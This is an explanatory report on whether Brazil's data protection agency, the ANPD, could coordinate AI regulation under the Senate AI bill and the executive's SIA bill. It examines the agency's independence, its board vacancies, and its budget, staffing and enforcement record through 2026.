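# Can Brazil's data protection agency (ANPD) coordinate AI regulation?

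## What is the ANPD, and what job would the AI bills give it?

The Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD) is Brazil's federal data protection regulator. It enforces the general data protection law (Law 13.709 of 2018, or LGPD), which governs what companies and public bodies may do with personal data. It also enforces the Digital ECA (Law 15.211 of 2025), which protects children and adolescents online. A board of five directors, including a president, runs the agency. The agency writes rules, enforces them, and teaches the public and organisations that hold data what the law requires.

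The agency opened in November 2020. In the six years since, it has issued eight regulations and formal interpretations and 13 guides, carried out 70 inspections, and opened 36 proceedings that could end in a penalty, eight of which are complete (Queiroz, 2026, *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD com 78% dos processos sancionadores sem conclusão*). In August 2026 it fined ByteDance Brasil, which controls TikTok in Brazil, R$153.7 million over its handling of children's data. The agency also has an agreement to run joint educational campaigns with NIC.br, the body that manages Brazil's internet domain, according to CGI.br (2026), the committee that sets guidelines for the Brazilian internet.

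The ANPD is a special autarchy, a federal body with its own legal personality, assets and budget that is linked to a ministry but not part of it. It is also a regulatory agency, which means it is listed in the Agencies Law (Law 13.848 of 2019) and has the autonomy guarantees and accountability duties set out there. It became a regulatory agency in September 2025 through a provisional measure, a presidential act that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress converts it into a statute in time. Congress did so in February 2026 with Law 15.352. Before the change, the "A" in ANPD stood for "Authority", and older documents still use that name.

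### A network of regulators, with one at the centre

Two bills in Congress would add AI to the ANPD's work. PL 2338/2023, the Senate AI bill, would create a general AI law with rights for people affected by AI systems and duties for the companies that build and use them. PL 6237/2025, the executive's SIA bill, deals almost entirely with who regulates AI.

Both bills would set up a national system, the SIA, instead of a single AI agency. Its main members would be the sectoral authorities, the federal bodies that already regulate a particular field, such as telecoms, health or banking. Each would regulate AI within its own field, and one central authority would keep their rules consistent and cover whatever they leave out. This avoids creating a new agency for all of AI, which would have to learn about medicine, credit and electricity grids from scratch and would then come into conflict with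 the regulators that already know those fields.

The definitions come from Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, who drafted the text for the Senate's AI committee. His *Complementação de voto* describes the SIA as a regulatory ecosystem coordinated by a "competent authority", with no hierarchy between that authority and the sectoral ones. Gomes saw the SIA as a network of public bodies, and he rejected another senator's proposal to give employers' confederations three representatives in it. His reason was that the SIA exists to coordinate regulators, not to represent interests.

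Articles 45 to 47 of the Senate AI bill would make the ANPD the competent authority, and therefore the coordinator of the SIA. The ANPD would write general norms, which are binding rules for all sectors, and sectoral authorities would write specific rules within them. It would also be the residual regulator, responsible for AI wherever no sectoral authority exists.

The bill gives the ANPD fairly modest control over the other regulators, as its rules on high-risk AI show. Article 14 lists twelve high-risk purposes, from student admissions to border control, and the bill's main duties apply to AI used for them. Under article 16, the sectoral authorities decide which systems in their markets belong on the list, and they receive the developers' impact assessments. Their view prevails on technical and sector-specific questions. The ANPD issues general guidance about effects on fundamental rights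 and publishes a consolidated list of the sectoral authorities' decisions. It also sets the deadlines for explaining an AI decision to the person affected, and it can order a company to reclassify a system, though only in collaboration with the sectoral authorities.

The residual role worried senators more. Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus tried to remove it, arguing that articles 46 and 47 granted the same power twice and concentrated too much of it in one body. Marcos Rogério also wanted to delete article 47. Gomes kept the role but reworded article 47 to clarify that the competent authority acts only where an economic activity has no sectoral authority.

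The bill did not name the ANPD at first, and a 2024 draft left the executive to choose the competent authority. Gomes presented versions in June, July and November that year, and later drafting named the ANPD. Article 4 still defines the authority in general terms, as a federal entity "with technical and decision-making autonomy" that will coordinate the SIA. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024.

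### Why the President sent a second bill

Naming the ANPD in the Senate AI bill created a constitutional problem because a senator, Rodrigo Pacheco, proposed the bill. Under article 61 of the constitution, only the President may propose laws that create executive bodies or give them new duties. Brazilian lawyers call a breach of this rule a defect of initiative, and the Supreme Federal Court has held that the President cannot fix it by signing the bill. If the bill became law as it stood, a company that the ANPD had fined could argue in court that the agency never validly acquired the power to fine it.

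On 8 December 2025 the President sent Congress the executive's SIA bill, which according to CGI.br was meant to avoid the defect. Marques Junior (2025), of the lawyers' institute IAB, reproduces the bill and the ministers' explanatory statement. The ministers were less direct, writing that they found it necessary and opportune for the executive to propose how it should organise itself.

Besides repeating the Senate's articles under a valid signature, the President's text places a new council of ministers, the CBIA, above the ANPD. The council would set strategic guidelines that the ANPD must carry out. The text also leaves much to the Senate AI bill. The ANPD would set the format of algorithmic impact assessments (analyses of how a system affects people's fundamental rights), but the general duty to produce one is in the Senate text. Similarly, the regulators would define "new" high-risk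 uses, but the existing ones are in the Senate text. If Congress passed only the President's bill, Brazil would have a full set of AI regulators with very little to enforce. Passing only the Senate's bill would create the duties but leave the ANPD's right to enforce them open to legal challenge.

Articles 5 to 8 of the executive's SIA bill contain the ANPD's powers. The main ones are:

- binding general norms, including on what companies must disclose about their AI, how they carry out impact assessments and how they report serious incidents (article 5);
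- guidelines on how people exercise their rights against those who develop or use AI (article 5);
- a public list of high-risk uses that shows which sectoral authority handles each (article 5);
- questions to public bodies about the data behind their high-risk systems, which the ANPD can follow up with recommendations (article 5);
- accreditation of outside institutions that want access to data for audits and research (article 5);
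- agreements with other SIA members on how to divide their work (article 5);
- full power to make rules, inspect and punish, as residual regulator (article 6);
- the definition of new high-risk uses in its residual field, and a standard procedure that the sectoral authorities must also follow when they define theirs (article 7);
- casework in the residual field, such as audits, anonymous complaints, orders to reclassify a system and settlements with companies (article 8).

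The ANPD must consult the other members of the SIA before it issues a general norm. Their comments are not binding, but the ANPD must publish its analysis of them together with a regulatory impact analysis.

Most of the forceful powers are in articles 6 and 8, which give them to the ANPD as residual regulator, meaning the regulator of companies that no other regulator supervises. In that role it can do everything a regulator does. For the sectoral authorities, it mainly sets formats, procedures and general rules. The ANPD would therefore be strongest where it has no other regulators to coordinate.

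The two designs compare as follows.

| | Senate AI bill (PL 2338/2023) | Executive's SIA bill (PL 6237/2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Top body | The ANPD, as competent authority | The CBIA: the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD |
| ANPD's role | Coordinator, author of general norms, residual regulator | Author of general norms, residual regulator, one seat on the CBIA |
| Sectoral authorities | Federal bodies that regulate a specific sector; they prevail on technical and sector-specific matters | Bodies that the executive will name later; they write specific rules within the binding general norms |
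| Advisory committees | CRIA (a council for regulatory cooperation) and CECIA (experts and scientists) | CRIA (now a committee of civil society and business) and CECIA; the executive decides who sits on them |

### Two products, two regulators

The Senate AI bill counts recruitment and candidate screening as high-risk. A company that develops and sells software for ranking job applicants would therefore have to carry out an impact assessment, and a rejected applicant could demand an explanation and, within limits, a human review. Because Brazil has no recruitment regulator, the ANPD would receive the assessment, hear complaints, audit the software if necessary and impose any penalty. The developer might argue that its software isn't high-risk because it only puts applications in order and doesn't influence who gets the job. The bill does exempt such systems from the high-risk class, so the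 ANPD would have to decide whether this one qualified.

The bill treats diagnostic aids, such as software that reads X-rays for signs of disease, as high-risk where they pose a relevant risk to patients' physical or mental integrity. Brazil already has a regulator for these tools in Anvisa, the federal health surveillance agency, which approves medical devices, including software. Anvisa would decide which diagnostic tools count as high-risk, write the specific rules for them, study the assessments and carry out inspections. The ANPD would supply the format for the assessment and the incident reports, and would publish the tool's category with Anvisa's name beside it. It would also keep its present powers over the patients' data. A hospital that used the software would deal with both agencies on different questions.

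These answers hold only if the executive names the expected sectoral authorities. Article 1 of its bill leaves the list to a later executive act. If that act named the labour ministry, oversight of the hiring tool could move there and the ANPD's residual jurisdiction would shrink.

The case is harder if a bank buys the hiring software. Article 6 gives the ANPD authority over economic and social activities that no sectoral regulator covers, but it has no rule for identifying the activity. The central bank takes the case if the activity is banking, and the ANPD takes it if the activity is hiring. Hiring seems the more sensible reading, since bank supervisors learn little about recruitment from their work, but the text allows both. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Article 8 lets the ANPD and every sectoral authority designate such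 a model as one of "material relevance", but it has no rule for who goes first when banks, schools and clinics all use the same model.

### Where the bills stand

The Senate has passed its AI bill, which is now before the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first. If the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the senators, who can reject the changes.

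By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, Startupi reported in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

As far as the published record shows, the Chamber had still not voted on the AI bill in early December 2026, after the elections. It did approve a bill on competition in digital markets, and Motta welcomed the approval on 3 December in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. The executive's SIA bill is also pending in the Chamber, where the constitution requires the President's bills to begin. Ribeiro's report may well determine which of the two designs the deputies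 vote on.

In the meantime, the ANPD can act on AI only under the laws it already enforces, mainly when a system processes personal data. It is planning more work under those laws, and on 1 September 2026 the ANPD (2026) opened a consultation on the rules it should write in 2027 and 2028, with AI among the topics.

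## How independent is the ANPD of the government?

The ANPD has made its own regulatory decisions since it opened, but at first it lacked control over its budget, staff and contracts. The governments of Jair Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva gave it more of that control in stages between 2020 and 2026. The President still chooses its directors, and its money still comes through the federal budget.

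### From an office in the Presidency to an agency

A provisional measure created the ANPD in December 2018, but the agency began work only in November 2020, when Bolsonaro appointed its first president-director, Waldemar Ortunho. It was then part of the Presidency. No other authority had to approve its decisions, as the agency explains in its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), but the Presidency supplied its budget, services and equipment. It had 36 appointed posts and no staff of its own, so everyone who worked there was on loan from another public body.

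In June 2022, provisional measure 1.124 separated the ANPD from the Presidency by making it a special autarchy with administrative autonomy. Congress converted the measure into Law 14.460 that October. The agency was still too small to make much use of its autonomy, and the Presidency continued to provide administrative support. In January 2023, weeks after Lula took office, a decree linked the ANPD to the Ministry of Justice and Public Security, which took over that support. Neither step changed how the President chose directors or how long they served.

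Provisional measure 1.317 made the ANPD a regulatory agency in September 2025, the largest change so far. The statute now lists functional, technical, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy, according to Senado Federal's *Sumário Executivo de Medida Provisória*. The measure also gave the agency an internal audit unit and its own career track for staff. It kept the agency linked to the Ministry of Justice, let the sitting directors finish their terms, and left the President to set the agency's structure by decree.

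In 2020 the Presidency controlled the Authority's whole administrative structure. In March 2026, after Congress had confirmed an earlier measure as Law 15.352, Lula issued a decree that abolished the Authority from April and left the board to approve the new agency's internal rules (Presidência da República, *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026*, 2026). The board has used its new freedom. Director Lorena Giuberti Coutinho put to her colleagues a resolution that changed the number and distribution of the agency's appointed posts (Coutinho, *Voto nº 10/2026/DIR-LC/CD*, 2026).

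| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | None; organ of the Presidency | Its own, as a special autarchy | Unchanged | Its own, as a special autarchy and regulatory agency |
| Decisions | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Budget and administration | Supplied by the Presidency | Administrative autonomy, with support from the Presidency | Administrative autonomy, with support from the Ministry of Justice | Financial autonomy in the statute; new posts need budget authorisation |
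| Staff | 36 appointed posts; all staff on loan | No career of its own | No career of its own | Own career in law, not yet filled |
| Directors' terms | Four years, except on the staggered first board | Four years | Four years | Five years for new directors |
| Supervising body | Presidency | Presidency | Ministry of Justice | Ministry of Justice |

### What the Agencies Law adds

Article 3 of the Agencies Law defines a regulatory agency partly by the absence of hierarchical subordination. A ministry may supervise the ANPD, but the minister has no general authority to give it orders. The law also requires the agency to account for its work in a detailed annual report and to adopt an annual management plan. The ANPD did not yet have such a plan when it reported on 2025.

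Before the ANPD gained agency status, the LGPD already gave its directors fixed terms. They could lose their posts only if they resigned, were convicted in court with no appeal left, or were dismissed after a disciplinary process. Agency status adds stricter rules on who can become a director and on what happens when a seat is empty. These rules come from Law 9.986 of 2000, which covers the staffing of all federal agencies.

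Under that law, a candidate needs a relevant degree and substantial experience. For example, ten years in senior management in the field or four years as a university teacher or researcher in it is enough. The President cannot nominate ministers, sitting legislators or party officials, or their close relatives. The President also cannot nominate anyone who has worked on an election campaign in the past three years or has a stake in a company in the regulated sector. How far the ban on company stakes reaches at the ANPD is unclear, since almost every company in Brazil handles personal data.

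### How Congress passed the measure

On 17 September 2025, the date of the Digital ECA, Lula issued provisional measure 1.317 and put the ANPD in charge of enforcing the new law. The measure went first to a joint committee of deputies and senators. Its rapporteur, Senator Alessandro Vieira, did not change the agency's design. His main change was to add the date the Digital ECA would take effect, which a separate provisional measure had brought forward to six months after publication, according to Senado Federal's *Quadro-Síntese da Ordem do Dia* (2026). The final text in the Diário Oficial da União (2026) sets the date as 17 March 2026.

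The committee hardly debated the agency's independence. When Vieira presented his report on 16 December, Alberto Fraga, a deputy from Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, asked for more time, saying the text shortened deadlines that his party wanted to study. He probably meant the start date of the Digital ECA. Vieira had just told the committee that his text kept the transition period already in force. The committee gave Fraga a day, then approved the report in a two-minute sitting (Congresso Nacional, *Ata da 2ª Reunião da Comissão Mista da Medida Provisória n° 1317*, 2025). It rejected all 40 amendments as unconstitutional.

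The Chamber approved the measure on 9 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Brazil's Chamber Approves Measure Making ANPD an Autonomous Regulator*, put the vote at 271 to 127. The Senate approved it on 24 February, one day before it would have lapsed, and Lula signed the law the next day.

Since then, some critics have accused the ANPD of censorship and of having "superpowers" over social networks. Ortunho answered them in an interview with the magazine Veja, which Motta (2026) reported in *Presidente da ANPD rebate ataques por ‘superpoderes’ e defende cerco às redes*. He attributed the charge of censorship to people who oppose the agency's inspections, and described the ANPD as an organ of the state. In Brazil that phrase distinguishes permanent institutions from the government of the day. Rodrigues and Carrara (2026), in *ANPD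 como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados*, also see agency status as a way to make data protection a permanent policy. Both claims depend on the government being unable to steer the agency, and the critics would have a much stronger case if it took instructions from ministers.

### Who chooses the directors

The President nominates all five ANPD directors and the Senate approves them, as is normal for federal agencies. In December 2024, Lula sent the Senate 14 nominations for eight such agencies, Congresso em Foco reported.

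The Senate has readily approved presidents' nominees to the ANPD's board. In October 2020 it approved Ortunho by 39 votes to 5 and Arthur Sabbat by 47 to 5 (Serpro, *Senado aprova nomes para primeira diretoria da ANPD*, 2020). It later approved two of Lula's nominees, Iagê Zendron Miola by 38 to 4 (Senado Federal, *Mensagem (SF) n° 31, de 2024*, 2024) and Coutinho by 57 to 4 (Senado Federal, *Mensagem (SF) n° 34, de 2025*, 2025).

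The fixed term is the better protection. Ortunho had a six-year term because the law staggered the terms of the first board. Lula's government could not simply replace him, so he ran the ANPD for almost four years under Lula, who had defeated the president who appointed him.

Three of Bolsonaro's five nominees to the first board were military officers, as Congresso em Foco reported at the time, and this also drew criticism. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, calls Ortunho controversial, especially because of the military presence in a body that protects fundamental rights. The objection was reasonable in 2020, when the ANPD was also part of the Presidency, but the last of the three officers has now left. Queiroz criticises Ortunho's record for unfinished cases and missing rules, but does not accuse him of favouring the armed forces or Bolsonaro.

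### Empty seats

Vacancies are now a more serious problem. Sabbat's term ended in November 2025, and his seat was still empty in late June 2026. Ortunho's term ended in November 2026, and director Miriam Wimmer's will end on 15 December. *Deadlock over key appointments unlikely to constrain Brazil's privacy watchdog* (Santiago, 2026) reported in July that there was no guarantee the government would fill Ortunho's and Wimmer's seats by the end of the year.

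Miola has temporarily taken over Ortunho's role. He signed an ordinance as interim president-director on 27 November, according to *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* (Queiroz, 2026). Unless new directors arrive by mid-December, he and Coutinho will be the only members with full terms.

Under Law 9.986, the board proposes three of the agency's senior officials for each vacancy, and the President designates one as a substitute until a permanent director takes office. A substitute can serve for up to 180 days (Petronotícias, *Júlio Nishida assumirá temporariamente vaga de diretor da ANP*, 2026). This protects the agency to some extent, since the President can't use a vacancy to install an outsider without the Senate's approval.

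The ANPD was slow to use the remedy. It began preparing its lists in March 2026, four months after Sabbat left, and then waited for the decree on its new structure. The file containing ANPD's *Voto nº 3/2026/GABDIR1/CD* (2026) shows that the directors voted at the end of June. They put the same three superintendents on all three lists, in a different order each time. Wimmer, who wrote the proposal, warned that further delay in naming a director could harm the agency's work. Santiago was less worried, because the agency had grown stronger and temporary appointees could fill the gaps.

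Other agencies also rely on stand-ins. O Tempo's *Governo federal designa novos substitutos para a diretoria colegiada da ANS* (2026) reports that Lula designated substitutes at the health insurance agency in September. Jornal de Brasília's *Anatel formaliza indicação de Alexandre Freire para função de presidente interino* (2026) reports that the telecoms agency, Anatel, arranged for an interim president from 5 November. The vacancies at the ANPD are therefore not evidence that the government has singled it out. But the oil agency had arranged its substitute before the outgoing director's term ended, while Sabbat's seat at the ANPD was empty for more than seven months.

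The delay also weakens the staggered terms, which exist to stop one president from choosing most of the board at once. If Sabbat's seat is still open when Wimmer leaves, three of the five seats will be vacant at the same time. The 2025 measure has a transition rule that spreads out the end dates of new terms, but whoever makes the three appointments will still have chosen a majority of the board.

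### The ministry, the money and the state's own data

The ANPD is linked to the Ministry of Justice, but by law it does not take orders from the ministry. It does rely on the ministry for contracts and other administrative support, which the Presidency used to provide, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the ministry. The ministry is also an awkward supervisor for a data protection agency because it oversees the Federal Police, which holds large amounts of sensitive personal data.

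The ANPD's financial autonomy is also limited. The agency can fill its new posts only if the budget has money for them and the annual budget guidelines law specifically authorises the hiring. Fines under the LGPD go to a public fund for collective rights, so the agency can't make up a shortfall by fining more companies, but it also has no financial incentive to fine them. A council inside the Ministry of Justice, on which the ANPD has one representative, manages that fund. Most of the agency's staff are still on loan or on temporary contracts, so many have careers to return to elsewhere in government.

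These ties matter most when the ANPD investigates the state. Decree 12.881 lets it audit any public body's data processing and demand details about it. If a federal body breaks the LGPD, the agency must notify the government's internal auditors. The agency has used its powers against public bodies. In June 2026 it was considering penalty proceedings against 21 organisations, some of them public, for ignoring orders to name a data protection officer and open a channel for complaints, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026). It later opened proceedings against all 21, Queiroz reports. It is also investigating the city of Feira de Santana, which published personal information about more than 600 people with HIV or other health conditions.

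But a city government has no power over the ANPD, and failing to name a data protection officer is easy to prove. How public bodies share personal data is one of the questions on which the agency's independence would matter most, because rules on it would affect the federal government much more. Queiroz points out that the ANPD has still not finished those rules after six years. Over the same period, the federal government has been connecting more of its databases. The delay doesn't prove that anyone put pressure on the agency, which is also late with rules on biometric and health data.

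The European Union provides an outside check on the ANPD's independence. The European Commission can recognise a country's data protection as adequate, which allows personal data to flow there from the EU without extra safeguards. Article 45 of the EU's data protection regulation requires the Commission to consider first whether the country has an independent and effective regulator, so its adequacy decision on Brazil is some evidence that the ANPD is independent. The Commission must also monitor the country afterwards and can withdraw its recognition, so a Brazilian government that took control of the ANPD would put those data flows at risk. However, adequacy concerns personal data and is little help in deciding who should direct AI policy.

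### Could a council of ministers direct the ANPD?

The executive's SIA bill would create a new tie to the government through the CBIA, its council of ministers. Article 2 of the text that Marques Junior reproduces gives the council three powers that bear directly on the agency:

- Item III lets it approve policies and strategic guidelines for regulating AI, which the ANPD and the sectoral authorities must implement.
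- Item IV lets it set guidelines for coordinating the sectoral authorities' powers.
- Item V lets it require the ANPD or a sectoral authority to open a review of the list of high-risk uses.

There is a good case that this would subordinate the ANPD. Item III covers regulation as well as the usual government work of promoting research and industry. The agency would be one of six council members, and the other five would be ministers. The council must consult SIA members before it approves guidelines, but it need not follow their advice. Item IV also gives ministers much of the coordinating role that the Senate AI bill assigns to the ANPD.

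Article 9 adds to the concern because it requires the ANPD and the sectoral authorities to follow the council's guidelines when they decide where to relax or waive a company's obligations. Suppose the council approved a guideline in favour of lighter duties for benefit-fraud detection software, which ministries themselves use. Where the ANPD was the residual regulator, it would have to apply a policy written by the people whose systems it was supposed to check.

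The opposing case is that elected governments normally set policy and agencies carry it out. Brazil's oil agency must implement a national oil policy, on which a council of ministers advises the President, yet few people would say the agency has lost its independence. The CBIA would have no power to decide a case, cancel a fine or hear an appeal. Under item V it could make the ANPD open a review but not dictate the result. The ANPD would keep its power to issue binding general norms, and the Agencies Law would still rule out hierarchical subordination.

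This defence works well for individual cases, because a company under investigation by the ANPD could not use the bill to have ministers stop the investigation. It works less well for rules and coordination, because the bill doesn't define a "strategic" guideline. A guideline could be as broad as saying that AI regulation should protect children, or specific enough to list the systems the ANPD must exempt, which would leave the agency very little discretion. The comparison with oil also has a weakness, since the ANPD would be regulating the government's own use of AI. The vacancies make government pressure harder to withstand, because an interim president-director would struggle to resist several ministers.

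Item I of article 2 of the bill lets the council set general AI policy "without prejudice" to the powers of other public bodies, but items III and IV have no such limit. If the Chamber added the same wording to those items, the ANPD would have a much stronger legal basis for refusing a guideline that intruded on its own decisions.

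## Does the ANPD have the money and staff?

The ANPD's staff more than doubled between September 2025 and October 2026, but most of the new staff are on temporary contracts, and the agency has not yet hired any career specialists of its own. Its budget fell for three years in a row, then grew again for 2026. The agency finishes few of the rules and penalty cases it starts, and the AI bills would give it more rules to write and more penalty cases to handle.

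### A shrinking budget

*Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Ortunho, 2025) showed the Chamber of Deputies that the agency's budget fell by 63% between 2022 and 2025, while its staff doubled. The last column of the table adds the government's proposed 2026 budget and the latest staff count.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
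| Budget (R$ million) | – | 38.1 | 36.8 | 23.9 | 14.0 | 15.6 (proposed) |
| Staff | 50 | 77 | 121 | 141 | 157 | 412 (October) |

The ANPD's budget per employee fell from about R$495,000 in 2022 to R$89,000 in 2025. The amounts for 2025 and 2026 cover only discretionary spending, the part of the budget not fixed by law, which pays for contracts, technology and premises. If the earlier amounts also covered other spending, the actual fall was smaller.

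In Ortunho's comparison of 12 agencies, the ANPD had the least discretionary money for running costs in the government's 2026 budget proposal, at R$15.5 million. ANA, the water agency, had the next smallest amount, R$29.6 million, which was 1.9 times the ANPD's. Anatel had R$205.1 million, or 13.2 times the ANPD's. The ANPD was also the only agency with no money for specific programmes. With that money included, ANA's total rose to R$318.9 million, more than 20 times the ANPD's.

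Such ratios are a poor measure of need, because a telecoms regulator has equipment and regional offices to maintain. The ANPD's own estimate is more useful, although an agency asking for money has reason to overestimate. Ortunho's chart appears to show that the agency would need R$24.7 million in 2026 without any expansion and R$39.0 million with it, rising to R$40.7 million in 2027. The costs are premises, furniture, outsourced workers, technology and reimbursements to the Ministry of Justice. On those figures, the government's proposal would have covered 63% of what the agency needed even without expanding.

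The R$39.0 million request looks modest given how much the agency has grown. It is about what the agency had in 2022, without adjusting for inflation. Divided among the staff the agency had by October 2026, it comes to R$95,000 per person, barely more than in 2025, when money was tight.

The ANPD got a larger budget for 2026, according to its annual report, which doesn't give the amount. Hiring in 2027 will depend on that year's budget. The budget bill provides for filling 48,826 existing public-sector posts and creating another 4,704, at an estimated cost of R$4.4 billion, according to Senado Notícias' *Proposta orçamentária prevê preenchimento de 53.530 vagas no setor público* (2026).

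### Purchases that fell behind

Besides lacking money, the ANPD fell well short of its purchasing target in 2025. It completed 34.54% of its planned purchases, or 47.87% by value, against a target of at least 80%. These figures cover only the purchasing plan, not the whole budget. The agency used a larger share of its budget than in 2024.

The ANPD said it had concentrated on continuous services and essential purchases, and that some unfinished contracts were at an advanced stage when the year ended. It did meet its separate target for technology purchases, completing 43% of the planned contracts against a goal of 30%. The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The agency completed only a third of its planned purchases overall, so either the plan was unrealistic or the agency had too few people to carry it out. If it lacked people to run tenders, a bigger budget would not help much at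 first. The agency seems to recognise this risk, since it made spending more of its budget a goal for 2026.

### Borrowed and temporary staff

Secondees, who are on loan from other public bodies, are still the ANPD's largest staff group. Queiroz reports that in October 2026 the agency had 412 staff, including 188 secondees, 171 temporary employees and 40 people posted from careers shared across the federal government. A year earlier it had 157 staff, or 218 counting contractors and interns.

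Secondment gave the agency experienced civil servants quickly. The agency has an unusual advantage in getting them because, until the end of 2028, other federal bodies cannot refuse its requests for staff, according to Senado Federal's summary of the 2025 provisional measure. But when secondees return to their old jobs, they take their knowledge of the agency's cases with them.

Staff turnover at the ANPD was 27.6% in 2025, which the agency counted as a success because its ceiling was 35%. The penalty cases it concluded in 2024 had taken 609 days on average. At that rate of turnover, about four in ten of the staff present when such a case opens would leave before the decision. The agency must also keep training replacements, and in 2025 it carried out only 44.03% of its staff development plan.

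The quicker remedy was to recruit for 213 temporary posts of up to five years. The government authorised the recruitment in 2024, the agency ran the selection process in 2025, and the recruits were due in 2026. The October count included 171 temporary employees, so the agency had probably filled about four-fifths of these posts.

The permanent remedy is taking longer. The 2025 measure created 200 career posts for specialists in data protection regulation, and filling them will increase government spending. The government said the posts would add no cost because it abolished 797 vacant administrative posts in exchange for them and 18 management posts, but it was not paying salaries for the vacant posts.

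By June 2026, the agency had permission to hold a competition for the career (Malagolini, 2026, *Concurso ANPD 2026 autorizado*). *ANPD confirma banca do seu primeiro concurso, com 50 vagas imediatas* (Gullino, 2026) reported on 1 December that the agency had chosen the organisation that will run the exams. The competition offers 50 of the 200 posts immediately, and the agency should publish the official notice in December. Candidates will sit the exams in 2027, so all 200 posts were still empty in early December 2026.

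Under *Decreto 12881* (2026), the management ministry also transferred 66 appointed posts and management functions to the ANPD, almost twice as many as the 36 posts it started with. Low pay may make some of them hard to fill. The agency recently opened the job of heading its security incidents unit to people from outside the civil service, at R$14,419.69 a month. Queiroz puts that at about half of what a private company pays an information security manager. The job matters because organisations reported 1,471 data security incidents to the agency between 2021 and late 2025, and reports rose by 28% in 2025.

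The ANPD pays outside consultants for some specialist work. It has transferred R$5.44 million to the United Nations Development Programme for studies on subjects within its own remit, according to *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria* (Queiroz, 2026). Five of the consultancies cost about R$82,800 each and cover topics such as AI, child protection and digital advertising. This is a sensible way to get a study done when the agency has no specialist, but the consultant will not be there when an inspector needs to apply the findings to a case.

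### What the agency finished

The agency's results for 2025 give a better idea of its capacity than its headcount does. The ANPD reported them against its own targets:

| Measure | Target for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Items on the rule-making agenda published | 2 | 0 |
| Public consultations and hearings | 6 | 5 |
| Studies published | 5 | 3 |
| Enforcement priorities completed (2024–2025) | Over 90% | 6 of 9 |
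| Average length of penalty cases | 10% shorter | No case concluded |
| Events organised | 2 | 9 |
| Joint actions with partners | 24 | 106 |

The ANPD easily beat its targets for events and partnerships but missed those for rules, studies and penalties. The latter three take months of work by people who know the details, so staff turnover disrupts that work most.

Penalty cases were already taking longer. In 2023 the agency concluded three of nine open cases, after an average of 474 days. In 2024 it concluded six of seven, after an average of 609 days, more than twice its baseline of 288. Part of the increase came from clearing a backlog, since all six cases dated from earlier years. The agency concluded no cases in 2025, which clearing the backlog does not explain.

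The penalty figures understate how much work the ANPD's inspectors did. They carried out 45 enforcement activities on people's data rights, against a target of ten, and another 27 on facial recognition. The three unfinished priorities all required drafting: two sets of guidance on data scraping and a set of safeguards for children online. The agency moved the safeguards to its 2026–2027 plan because of the Digital ECA.

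In 2026 the ANPD showed with its TikTok fine that it could take a large case through to a penalty. According to a 2025 tally by the law firm TozziniFreire, the agency had issued only one fine by then, for R$14,400. The TikTok fine was more than 10,000 times larger, and the agency based it on five violations of the LGPD (ANPD, 2026). The agency also ordered ByteDance to delete the data it had collected irregularly. ByteDance agreed to give users under 16 the strictest privacy settings by default and to stop showing advertisements to people in Brazil who use TikTok without an account. The company could still appeal to the ANPD's board, and Queiroz notes that the agency's six-year review does not make clear whether the company has paid.

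Queiroz also calculates that 78% of the 36 penalty cases the agency has ever opened remain unfinished. This makes the agency look slower than it is, because 21 of them are the recent cases against organisations that ignored its orders about data protection officers. If none of those 21 had closed by October 2026, the agency had finished eight of the other 15. Eight decisions in six years is still very few for a national regulator.

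Rule-making has also been slow. By October 2026 the agency had completed or closed two of the 19 items on its 2025–2026 agenda. It finished one of them in the first half of the year, a set of guidelines for a national data protection policy (Machado and Vieira, 2026, *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026*).

More staff would not have prevented all of this delay. At the end of June, five items were waiting for the board, including guides on high-risk data processing and anonymizing data. Until the government fills the board's empty seats, new specialists could produce drafts faster than the directors can approve them.

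### A second law to enforce

The Digital ECA covers technology products and services that children are likely to use, with rules on age checks, parental supervision, video games and advertising. The ANPD has to explain which companies the law covers, set standards for age checks, inspect platforms and punish breaches. The superintendency that writes the ANPD's data protection rules also writes its rules under the Digital ECA.

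The agency has moved quickly on the Digital ECA. It added three projects on the law to its agenda in December 2025. By early July 2026 it had consulted the public on two draft guides, one on the law's scope and general duties and one on age checks. It also has a timetable for companies to introduce reliable age checks, and it made TikTok's compliance plan subject to it. But the rule on inspections and penalties was still a draft waiting for the board at the end of June, more than three months after the law took effect. The agency imposed the TikTok fine under the LGPD for earlier conduct, so the fine is not a result of the Digital ECA.

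The AI project has moved much more slowly. It concerns how the LGPD applies to AI, especially the right to ask for a review of an automated decision. The agency started it in May 2024 and asked for public comments that November, but its staff were still writing the draft in June 2026, according to Machado and Vieira. The original agenda gave priority to projects carried over from 2023–2024, including this one, but the children's projects overtook it.

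The Digital ECA cannot account for all of that delay, since the AI project was already 19 months old when the children's projects joined the agenda. Putting the children's projects first was reasonable, because companies had to comply with the Digital ECA from March 2026, while Congress has still not passed an AI law. But the order shows that when the agency has more work than it can handle, it puts laws with a start date ahead of work without a deadline.

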